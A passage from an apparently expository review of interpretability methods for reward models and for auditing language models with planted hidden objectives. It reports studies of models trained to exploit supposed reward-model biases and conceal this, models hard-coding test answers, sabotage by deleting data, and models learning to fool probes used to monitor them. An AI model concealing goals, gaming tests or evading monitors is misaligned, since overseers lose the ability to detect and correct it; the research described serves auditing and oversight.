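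A latent's name can be accurate and still suggest the wrong preference. In another dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability had little to do with the questions asked. Preferring answers that avoid sustainability and preferring answers that stay on topic would lead to nearly the same choices in the training data. A reward model trained on these data could learn the first preference and penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

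### Good reasoning or a finished answer

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for latents for good reasoning. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs and trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations on those solutions. They used a silhouette score to measure how well the two groups separated. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. It was 0.005 with all 16,384 latents and rose to 0.79 when they kept only the latents that distinguished the groups.

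Nagilla and colleagues then looked for simpler explanations. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that only counted words and phrases scored 0.75 on new examples, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Another classifier scored 0.70 using only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section was properly closed and whether it had a boxed answer. They concluded that the latents mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

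The selection step also inflated the 0.79, because the researchers chose latents by how well they separated these 2,000 solutions and then measured the separation on the same solutions. An SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all. The new SAE trained for only 500 small steps, which is very little for a dictionary of that size, so a better one might still find latents for reasoning. If the original reward favored finished, well-formatted answers, then "complete solution" may describe that reward correctly, and it would be a mistake to call it "good reasoning".

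### Preferences that a paraphrase can reverse

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines small changes that make a reward model prefer the worse answer. In the first test, GPT-4o reworded both answers, focusing on the words that most influenced the score, until the preference flipped. In the second, the researchers added a warning to the better answer that it may be misleading, and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe. They treat both changes as preserving the meaning. This is debatable for the warning, since a person might reasonably trust an answer less because of it.

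They attribute the reversals to unstable features, which predict preferences in the training data but shift when the wording changes. To look for them, they trained two classifiers to distinguish altered pairs from original ones, one using raw activations and the other using SAE latents. They also tried two repairs. One suppressed the latents that the alterations had raised most, and the other added a learned weighted sum of latents to the score. The table shows results for one of their four reward models on questions about harm.

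| | Reworded answers | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Detected from raw activations | 50.9% | 68.9% |
| Detected from latents | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Preferences restored by suppressing latents | 29.5% | 25.2% |
| Preferences restored by the learned correction | 20.5% | 81.3% |

Suppressing latents also made the model misjudge 14–16% of the original pairs, compared with 4–6% for the learned correction. The model had judged all the original pairs correctly before either change.

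The latents make the alterations much easier to detect, but the reworded answers raise the same problem as the finished solutions. The classifier compared original text with GPT-4o's text, so it may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. A comparison with rewordings that left the preference unchanged would help settle this. The repairs are a partial check, and they worked badly on reworded answers, so the latents that reveal a rewording may not be the ones that reverse the preference.

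### How much of the score the named latents explain

In SARM, the latents account for the entire score because the model computes it only from them. The latents' names explain less of the score, since some latents are almost never active and GPT-4o could name only those with enough examples. In the models studied by Riggs and Brinkmann and by Movva and colleagues, even the latents selected as most useful left a substantial part of the reward unexplained.

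Adding up contributions can also mislead. Nadaf calculated how much each attention and feed-forward layer contributed to the score in two reward models, then swapped that layer's activations between the better and worse answers and measured the change in score. Ranking the layers by calculated contribution did not match ranking them by measured effect, with an average correlation of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. Later layers respond to such a swap, and other parts of the network may compensate for it.

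Latents taken just before the final weights largely avoid this problem, because almost no computation comes after them. But Riggs and Brinkmann found that their SAEs for later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less accurately. The activations in those layers may not be sums of a few features.

Most of the names come from language models, and Zhang and colleagues' examples show how loosely they can fit. GPT-4o described one latent as derogatory or offensive, but the latent's examples include a mild joke about tourists in a bar and advice to live frugally under an alias. One sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Shi and colleagues compared how GPT-4o and people rated 500 latents for relevance to safety, and the ratings matched more than 80% of the time. But GPT-4o and people could agree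 on a latent's relevance to safety while misreading what it responds to.

Movva and colleagues used a stricter test. A second language model read only a latent's name and judged which answer in each of 300 new pairs fitted it better. The researchers kept the name if these judgements correlated significantly with the latent's values. With 32 latents to test, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough, and a name that barely passed would account for about 3% of the variation in its latent. They advise treating the names as a starting point and reading examples with both high and low values.

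Which latents get attention also depends on the judgement of a person or a language model. Beigi and colleagues reconstruct a reward from a trained model's answers, and in their tests it had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward. They then flag any latent that adds unusually much to the score of answers known to exploit the reward, and can retrain the model without those latents' contributions. The method needs examples of the exploit, so it cannot flag a latent for an exploit that nobody has noticed. Shi and colleagues' choice of 32 latents likewise depends on GPT-4o's judgements about safety. An SAE's latents also vary with its random seed, so another training run might have given GPT-4o different latents to choose from.

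## Finding a planted objective inside a language model

A language model outputs only text, so an investigator has to infer what it is pursuing and usually can't check the answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic created a case where the answer was known. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to pursue a secret objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about its training to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

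### A model that tries to please reward models

The secret objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly like. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. According to the documents, reward models like recipes with chocolate, for example, and dislike answers that send people to a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

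The model also began to act on the other five biases, although no training example rewarded it for doing so. Forty-seven separate habits would not explain this, which is the reason to call what the model learned an objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the same spread to held-out biases in a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model.

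At first, the model readily explained its behaviour. When asked about its odd use of numbers, for example, it attributed this to biases in reward models. After training against an automated interrogator, it almost never gave such explanations, even when the interrogator had already been given the secret. Two indirect methods also failed: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue a third-person text about an assistant's strange behaviour.

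In the original experiment, those two methods revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. At the higher rate, 20 samples have about a 91% chance of including at least one that does so. Prompting could therefore have given the auditor a lead, if the auditor recognised it among the other samples.

### What the latents added

An auditor with an SAE can start from an odd answer, such as a soup recipe containing chocolate, and list the latents active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. She then reads the passages that most strongly activate each latent. In the original game, the SAE's training text included the planted documents, so those passages could be descriptions of reward-model biases. She could then name what connected the chocolate to the model's other oddities.

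Much of that help came from the documents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents failed when their SAE had been trained without the planted documents. The SAE may have worked partly as a search engine for incriminating text.

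An ordinary search also worked well. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents only the pretraining documents, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that also had the later training data did worse because they mostly searched that data. In one sample report released by Anthropic, an agent found the fictional Oxford research but still reached the wrong conclusion, blaming the model's problems on fabricated content across virtually all areas of knowledge.

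The replication better shows what latents can contribute without the documents, because its SAE came from other researchers and had never been trained on those documents. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 latents most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One of them also fired on the planted documents and wherever the model acted on a bias, such as at a needless decimal point, a film recommendation or advice to vote. In the original Llama model, however, it had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical writing, and less so to text about machine learning.

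That latent was good evidence that several seemingly unrelated oddities had something in common. An auditor without the documents might still have labelled it "technical writing". Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether finding it would have helped a team.

Other researchers at Anthropic tested whether such features affect behaviour, using a method related to SAEs. A feature for the invented biases was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one when the same texts lacked the conversation format. One held-out bias was a supposed liking for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the invented-bias feature and several related ones cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The model's tendency to add chocolate to recipes depended much less on these features, because training had also built a more direct route from recipes to chocolate.

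### Objectives taught through documents

The experiment favoured SAEs because the objective began as English text. The model learned about "reward model biases" from documents that used that phrase, so any feature it formed for the concept was likely to have a human name, and the passages that activated the feature were likely to contain it. A goal that emerges from rewards alone may not be described in any documents the model learned from.

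In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) partly test how much this matters. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. All were also trained not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter form of training. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run.

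With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without them. With the stricter training, these tools made the agent slightly worse on both kinds of model. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model. The best tool overall, at 58.0%, used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which required no access to activations.

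SAEs did help in one case. A document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAE latents. In another case, the latents indicated the right topic but not the behaviour. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A latent for the input and output formats of programming problems was active, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

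The researchers first described the behaviours in both halves of the benchmark in English, so the comparison varies how a model learned a concept but includes only concepts that can be named. Implanted behaviours may also differ from natural ones, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether tools that help with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones. Implanted behaviours can also be easier to find. For another blind audit, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it.

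### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language instead of listing latents. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained one on about a million examples of questions with known answers, such as whether a text was positive or which words had come just before. They applied it to 20 models that each hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

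A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without being asked questions about them. Like an SAE, it compresses activations and then reconstructs them, but its compressed form is a few short passages of English. One language model turns the activations h into a text z, and a second turns z back into activations ĥ. The first model's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so training favours texts from which the second can recover h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs that recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

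Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested an NLA and an SAE on the planted objective, with both trained on generic text that excluded the Oxford documents. Agents that had an NLA but no access to the training data found the objective in 12–15% of runs. Without an NLA, they found it in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

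| What the auditor had to find | With SAEs | With descriptions in words |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word | 4% at most | 21% (oracle) |
| Scepticism about AI regulation, document-trained model | 50% | 88% (oracle) |
| The planted objective, without training data | Under 3% | 12–15% (NLA) |

Descriptions in words did better in all three tests, but the second row covers a single model, chosen as an example. Varied prompting found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, one more than the oracle.

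The NLA also had two advantages in the third test. First, it began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information from the planted documents. Second, the researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

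The first advantage may not be essential. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs trained for an original model lose little reconstruction accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an NLA will name the new concept.

### Does the investigator's vocabulary come back in?

Questions put to an oracle also bring in the researcher's own concepts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and in one version forced the answer to be one of those two words. That version could not detect a model with a third view of its situation. Oracles also answer when they are guessing, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026) notes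 that their answers don't indicate how certain they are.

An NLA's vocabulary comes mainly from its early training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first taught the NLA to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's instructions suggested kinds of feature to look for, such as grammar, genre and the direction of an argument. The researchers acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases. When they left it out, some runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Training for reconstruction can therefore produce codes that people cannot read, and the NLA uses English because the researchers start it in English and penalise it for drifting away.

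Even readable text may not describe what the activations represent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score compares two lists of numbers and does not measure whether the claims in the text are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can identify an activation without explaining what it represents.

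There is some evidence that the descriptions reveal more than that. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests attributes that a chat model has little reason to mention, such as the age of a blog's author or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the language model Qwen3-8B judged these attributes more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the original text. The descriptions therefore stated information that the model did not report when it read the text directly. But age and period are ordinary human concepts, so this result provides little evidence about concepts without names.

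English is still much less restrictive than a weighted sum of latents. One sentence can express that a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which required a product of two features in Othello. The investigator also no longer has to choose a short list of features in advance. However, if the goal depends on a concept that no short English phrase captures, an NLA is likely to output the nearest phrase or to leave the concept in the 20–40% of the variance it does not recover.

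### Inferring the reward from the answers

IRL needs only a model's behaviour, so it is useful when the activations are unavailable. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies it to language models, again using a weighted sum w·φ(s) of chosen features as the reward. The method looks for weights that score the model's own behaviour above the alternatives by some margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, emphasises neural reward models learned from human data, which don't require a handwritten list of features but must then be interpreted. *IR³* uses SAE latents to interpret the reward model.

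What an investigator can learn about the planted objective depends heavily on which features φ contains. Suppose she has one feature for each of the 47 trained biases, including chocolate and needless decimals, and fits the weights to conversations where those biases apply. She could get 47 positive weights and an excellent fit, but the fitted reward would predict nothing about the five held-out biases.

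A single feature, "reward models supposedly like this", would cover all 52 biases. It would also cover new biases described in a prompt, which the model became more likely to act on during training. The feature's value for a given answer also depends on what the model has learned about reward models, so a different set of planted documents would give the same answer a different value. An internal feature like the one in the replication might express this with one weight, whereas a list of text properties would need a new entry for every new bias.

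### A test without a name for the answer

Researchers could test these methods on an unnamed concept by starting with a scoring function g instead of a description. It might be a small network with random weights that turns a numerical representation of an answer into a score. They would reward a language model for answers with high scores and give it no documents about g. They could then calculate how any answer scores on the true objective, although nobody could describe that objective in words.

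Some English rule would probably still match g much of the time. Suppose "prefers short sentences" picks the same answer as g in 90% of training pairs, and the model has learned to follow g exactly. An auditor who reports the rule will correctly predict 90% of the model's choices on similar pairs, but none on a test made up only of pairs where the rule and g disagree. AuditBench checks whether one of the auditor's guesses matches a written description of the behaviour. The test above would instead require her to predict the model's choices, which she could do with a weighted sum of latents that she cannot name.

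The researchers would first have to use the same disagreements to confirm that the model had learned g and not the rule about short sentences. They would also need a second model, trained in the same way on an objective with an ordinary name. If auditors failed on both models, the missing name would not explain the failure.

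## Using a network's internal features as a training reward

If a weighted sum of learned features can predict what a network will choose, researchers can also use that sum as a reward to train a network. This is a harder test of the features than describing a goal, because a description only has to match the goal in situations the network already gets into. Training on the sum pushes the network into new situations, where a high score may no longer mean that the goal is being met.

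### Fitting a reward to learned features

Methods for zero-shot reinforcement learning state every reward in a learned basis. The agent first trains on recordings of its environment that contain no rewards. It learns features φ(s) and, for many different weight vectors z, a policy that earns as much as possible of the reward z·φ(s). Many of these methods rely on successor features, the same discounted feature totals that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched. When someone later supplies the rewards of a few states, the method finds z by least squares:

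z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

The agent then follows the policy it has already learned for that z, with no further training.

Any part of the reward that the features cannot express disappears at this step. Let e(s) be the leftover, so that r(s) = z·φ(s) + e(s). Then

E[φe] = E[φr] − E[φφᵀ]z = 0

Changing the weights cannot capture any of e, so the agent acts as if e did not exist. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) therefore guarantees an optimal policy only for rewards in the span of φ, which are those that exactly equal a weighted sum of the features.

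The fit can lose the whole reward in this way. Suppose the features are m and p from the Othello example, where m is +1 for "mine" and p is +1 on Black's turns, and someone rewards black discs, so r = pm. If m and p are independent and each is equally often +1 and −1, then E[m·pm] = E[p] = 0 and E[p·pm] = E[m] = 0. Both weights are therefore zero, and the agent has nothing to pursue. If all the labelled positions come from Black's turns, a weight of 1 on m fits them perfectly, but the agent then seeks white discs on White's turns.

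A better planner would not help. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that, for given features and rewards drawn from a simple random distribution, the best use an agent can make of z is to act optimally for the reward z·φ. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) points out that forward-backward representations, a related method that appears to cover any reward, also amount to projecting the reward onto learned features.

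More labelled states would not help either. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) divide the error into one part that shrinks as the number of labelled states grows and another that does not. They also found that irrelevant features do harm. When fewer than 1% of states bring any reward, these features correlate with it by chance and so receive weights. A penalty that concentrated each state's code in fewer features raised average success on 45 navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks from 38.0% to 48.4%. The penalty probably changed what the features encode, because only rotating the old features would have left their span, and so the fitted reward, unchanged.

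### Rewarding a language model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, used internal features to train Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking every claim would have provided a good reward but been expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of claims with web search, then trained four probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. The first probe finds checkable claims in the text, and the second estimates how likely each claim is to be false. The third scores Gemma's attempts to correct false claims, and the fourth scores its retractions.

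These probes are supervised. The researchers chose the concepts and Gemini supplied the labels, so the experiment does not show that features found without labels, such as SAE latents, would work as a reward. Prasad and colleagues class their method as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, and argue that a simple probe on existing features can learn fewer wrong rewards than a large reward model could.

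During training, whenever the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. For a retraction or correction, the reward multiplies the relevant probe's score by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the researchers also pushed the mix towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

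The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the response. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing how it represents the same text. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini.

The probes also run when the finished model answers questions. For each claim they flag, the model writes 32 responses. A majority vote decides whether to retract or correct the claim, and the reward probe picks the best response of that kind. That response goes into the answer before the model continues writing. With all of this in place, hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original Gemma.

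| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
| Corrections already in the text prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual errors | 13 |

Without the probes, the trained model keeps only the 10 points in the first row. The other 48 depend on monitoring the model and intervening while it writes, though choosing among 32 responses contributes only a little of that. Much of the reduction also needed no feature reward. Untrained Gemma, with the same monitor and with corrections inserted into its text, achieved an overall reduction of roughly 31%. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, 24.9 points of that came from preventing later errors.

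The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the 10-point improvement does not come from saying less. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. But Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a mistake it made consistently would count as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited its judgements by hand to guard against this.

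The probes also picked up information missing from Gemma's own ratings. With 256 responses to choose from, selecting by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10. However, the monitor caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

### A robot reward that rose without improving the robot

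*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports a failure with SAE latents. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise it. The researchers trained SAEs on Octo-Base, a policy that controls a robot arm by generating short sequences of movements, and tested the policy in a simulator. The latents differed between tasks and between phases of a task, and responded selectively to particular actions. In a small pilot, they were also associated with success.

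The researchers then used the latents as a reward without training the policy further. They generated several candidate movement sequences and had the robot carry out the one with the highest SAE reward. These sequences scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, so the reward was easy to raise, but choosing them did not improve the robot's performance.

| How the robot's movements were chosen | Episodes completed |
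|---|---|
| Octo's normal procedure | 4 of 4 |
| The researchers' manual sampler | 3 of 4 |
| Highest SAE reward | 1 of 4 |
| Highest score on random features | 1 of 4 |
| Random choice | 1 of 4 |

Four episodes per method is a very small sample. If the manual sampler and the SAE reward were equally good, and four of their eight episodes succeeded, the sampler would still have at least three of the four successes about a quarter of the time. Octo also completed every episode unaided, so the test could show harm but not an improvement over Octo's normal behaviour. The test is good evidence that the reward could rise without any gain in success, but it only weakly indicates how much harm the reward did.

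One possible explanation is that a latent distinguishes the phases of a task but not good movements from bad ones within a phase. Suppose a latent is active once the gripper holds an object. Episodes in which it becomes active will tend to succeed. But while the robot is still reaching, the candidate movement that activates the latent most may be one that closes the gripper too early. The latent's activation would then predict success among the movements Octo normally makes, but not among those that a search for high scores selects. Such a latent could be useless as a reward even if it describes what Octo is doing quite accurately.

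### Giving credit to single words

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave an SAE a more limited role. When a language model trains on mathematics problems, a program usually checks only the final answer. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model write several solutions to each problem and compares their rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution then gets the same credit A, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to an irrelevant remark.

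Zhao and colleagues keep this reward and adjust the credit within each solution. A frozen SAE encodes the model's activations at every token. They compare each token's code with those in the other solutions to the same problem, and give it a score S_t that is high if it resembles tokens in correct solutions more than tokens in incorrect ones. After standardising the scores, they set the credit to

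A_t = A + αS_t

where α controls the strength of the adjustment.

On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy across six mathematics tests rose from 35.6% with ordinary GRPO to 38.7% with SAE-based scores. Reversing the sign of the scores reduced it to 25.5%, so the direction of the signal matters. The evidence that the signal must come from an SAE is weaker. Using raw activations instead gave 36.5%, and about nine-tenths of the SAE's advantage over them came from two of the six tests, AIME25 and AMC. AIME25 has only 30 problems, and the SAE's advantage on it was a single correct answer.

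The scores respond to whether a step is correct. Inserting an error into a solution lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and fixing an error raised it by 0.16. But in geometry, the highest-scoring latents responded to topic words such as "spherical" and "volume", and the lowest-scoring ones to punctuation and filler. Part of the signal may therefore just reflect whether a word is about the problem.

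This method is also harder to exploit than the robot reward, because no latent has a fixed weight. If the model began to write "volume" everywhere, the word would appear in both correct and incorrect solutions, and its advantage would roughly cancel out. The program that checks answers also remains the main source of reward.

### Does training on a signal destroy it?

Many AI safety researchers object to any training on internal signals because they want to use the same signals to find out whether a model is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique." *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) made the same objection to Goodfire's work, and someone argued in reply that the training pressure would move into whichever parts of the network nobody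 understands.

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the objection for straightforward training of language models but argues that it depends on what the reward is able to change. The mathematics makes this clear. Let q be a score computed from activations as a model with policy π writes a text y. The gradient of the expected score has two terms:

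∇E[q] = E[q ∇log π(y)] + E[∇q]

The first term of the gradient makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second changes the activations so that the same text scores higher, which lets a model satisfy a probe without changing its behavior. Researchers can remove the second term by stopping the gradient from passing through the score.

| What computes the score | Can training change the score of the same text? |
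|---|---|
| The model in training, with gradients through the score | Yes, directly |
| The model in training, without gradients through the score (SAEPO) | Yes, as a side effect |
| A frozen copy (Gemma's reward probes) | No |

A model can still learn to fool a probe that runs on a frozen copy of it. Byrnes notes that if the model happens to deceive in a way the probe misses, the reward will reinforce that kind of deception. Prasad and colleagues say that the intended behaviour may have been easier for their model to learn than fooling the probe, and that this could change with more training. In their experiment, the reward probes picked successful responses about as often using the trained model's own activations as they did using the frozen copy's.

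In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also from Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a broader test. They penalised models when a probe detected cheating on their training tasks. When gradients passed through the probe's score, the models cheated less, but the original probe became much less reliable. A new linear probe, fitted to the trained model, could detect the cheating again. In a second experiment, scores from a frozen copy led to less harmful answers than continuously updated probes, at the same level of usefulness, and the trained model was easier to monitor afterwards.

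A new linear probe will not always be enough. Fel and colleagues describe three ways a probe can stop detecting a concept. The concept can move to another direction, vanish from the layer, or remain only in a nonlinear form, such as a product of two features, like the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT. Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples of the behaviour. These are easy to get for cheating on a test, but someone who fears that training has taught a model to hide its deception may have none.

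In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), chief scientist Tom McGrath agrees with critics that naively training a model against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. He describes a similar failure with SAE latents. A model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang learns both the mathematics and the slang. Researchers can use latents to identify the slang in the training update, but deleting those latents' directions from the update doesn't work for long, because the model finds another way to express what it learns from the data.

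McGrath proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, such as SAEs for training and activation oracles for testing. He acknowledges that this works less well the more assumptions the tools share. In an online discussion started by themanxloiner, he said he would endorse such training for the most advanced models only if someone found a strong solution to this problem.

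Neel Nanda takes a middle position in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He worries more about refitting a probe repeatedly during training than about using a frozen one, because a model trained against one probe after another may end up with representations that no probe can read. A commenter pointed out that an ordinary reward model is close to a linear probe on a network's last layer, and that years of training with such models have not obviously ruined interpretability. But reward models usually read a network separate from the one being trained, which makes them more like Goodfire's frozen copy than the case critics fear most.

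Training may also be less likely to disguise a concept if the model is allowed to keep it. Fel and colleagues penalised how much a model's output depends on a concept, rather than whether the concept is present. Under this penalty, a model that screens job applications could represent an applicant's gender as long as gender did not affect its score. They tested the method on bird photographs whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird during training. Accuracy reached its ceiling even for the group of images the model found hardest. Methods that tried to erase the background from the activations could leave traces that a nonlinear probe detected.

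## Whether dictionary features are stable enough to state a reward in

An investigator who writes a network's goal as a weighted sum of SAE latents relies on the dictionary of latents from one SAE training run. A different SAE size or random seed would produce a different dictionary. Almost any good dictionary will do if she can read the weights off the network, as with a reward model. But if she has to infer them from behaviour, two equally accurate dictionaries can lead her to infer different goals.

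### Swapping latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAE latents are canonical. Under their definition, canonical latents must also be atomic, meaning they don't break down into smaller units. Most of their experiments use eight SAEs for one layer of the language model GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each.

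To compare SAEs of two sizes, they use a method they call SAE stitching. They add a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is novel, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so they replace the overlapping latents in the smaller SAE with the new one. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In GPT-2, latents from the larger SAE with no similarity above 0.7 to any latent in the smaller one usually reduced the error when added.

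The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. On text that activated one of these, a latent for the phrase "make sure", the smaller SAE's error was 0.589 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was only 0.293 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some concepts, in addition to describing others more coarsely.

Other latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one to describe the same square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined latents, even though they add no information.

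To look for SAE directions that combine simpler ones, researchers can train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions instead of on activations. One meta-SAE, trained on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE, had 2,304 latents and used about four of them, on average, to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein split into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of the latents that made up a direction, it picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time.

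The parts are informative, but the meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. The meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity settings, so its latents may be no more atomic than the ones it decomposes.

### The same data with another seed

Even SAEs of the same size learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents in each pair one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the decoder directions, which rebuild activations, and once using the encoder directions, which detect features. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

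In an SAE with about 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. In one with about 33,000 latents on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

Latents without a match are often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict quite accurately from that description where the latent was active. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. An investigator using the second SAE would probably never think of the first concept.

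How much SAEs disagree depends on their design and training. Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. SAEs with the penalty on total activity described earlier agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents for each input. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of latents recurred in all three of their TopK SAEs when k was 64, but only 3.4% when k was 256. At 256, most latents were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% recurred.

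### What the unstable latents have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. Training for ten times as long reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

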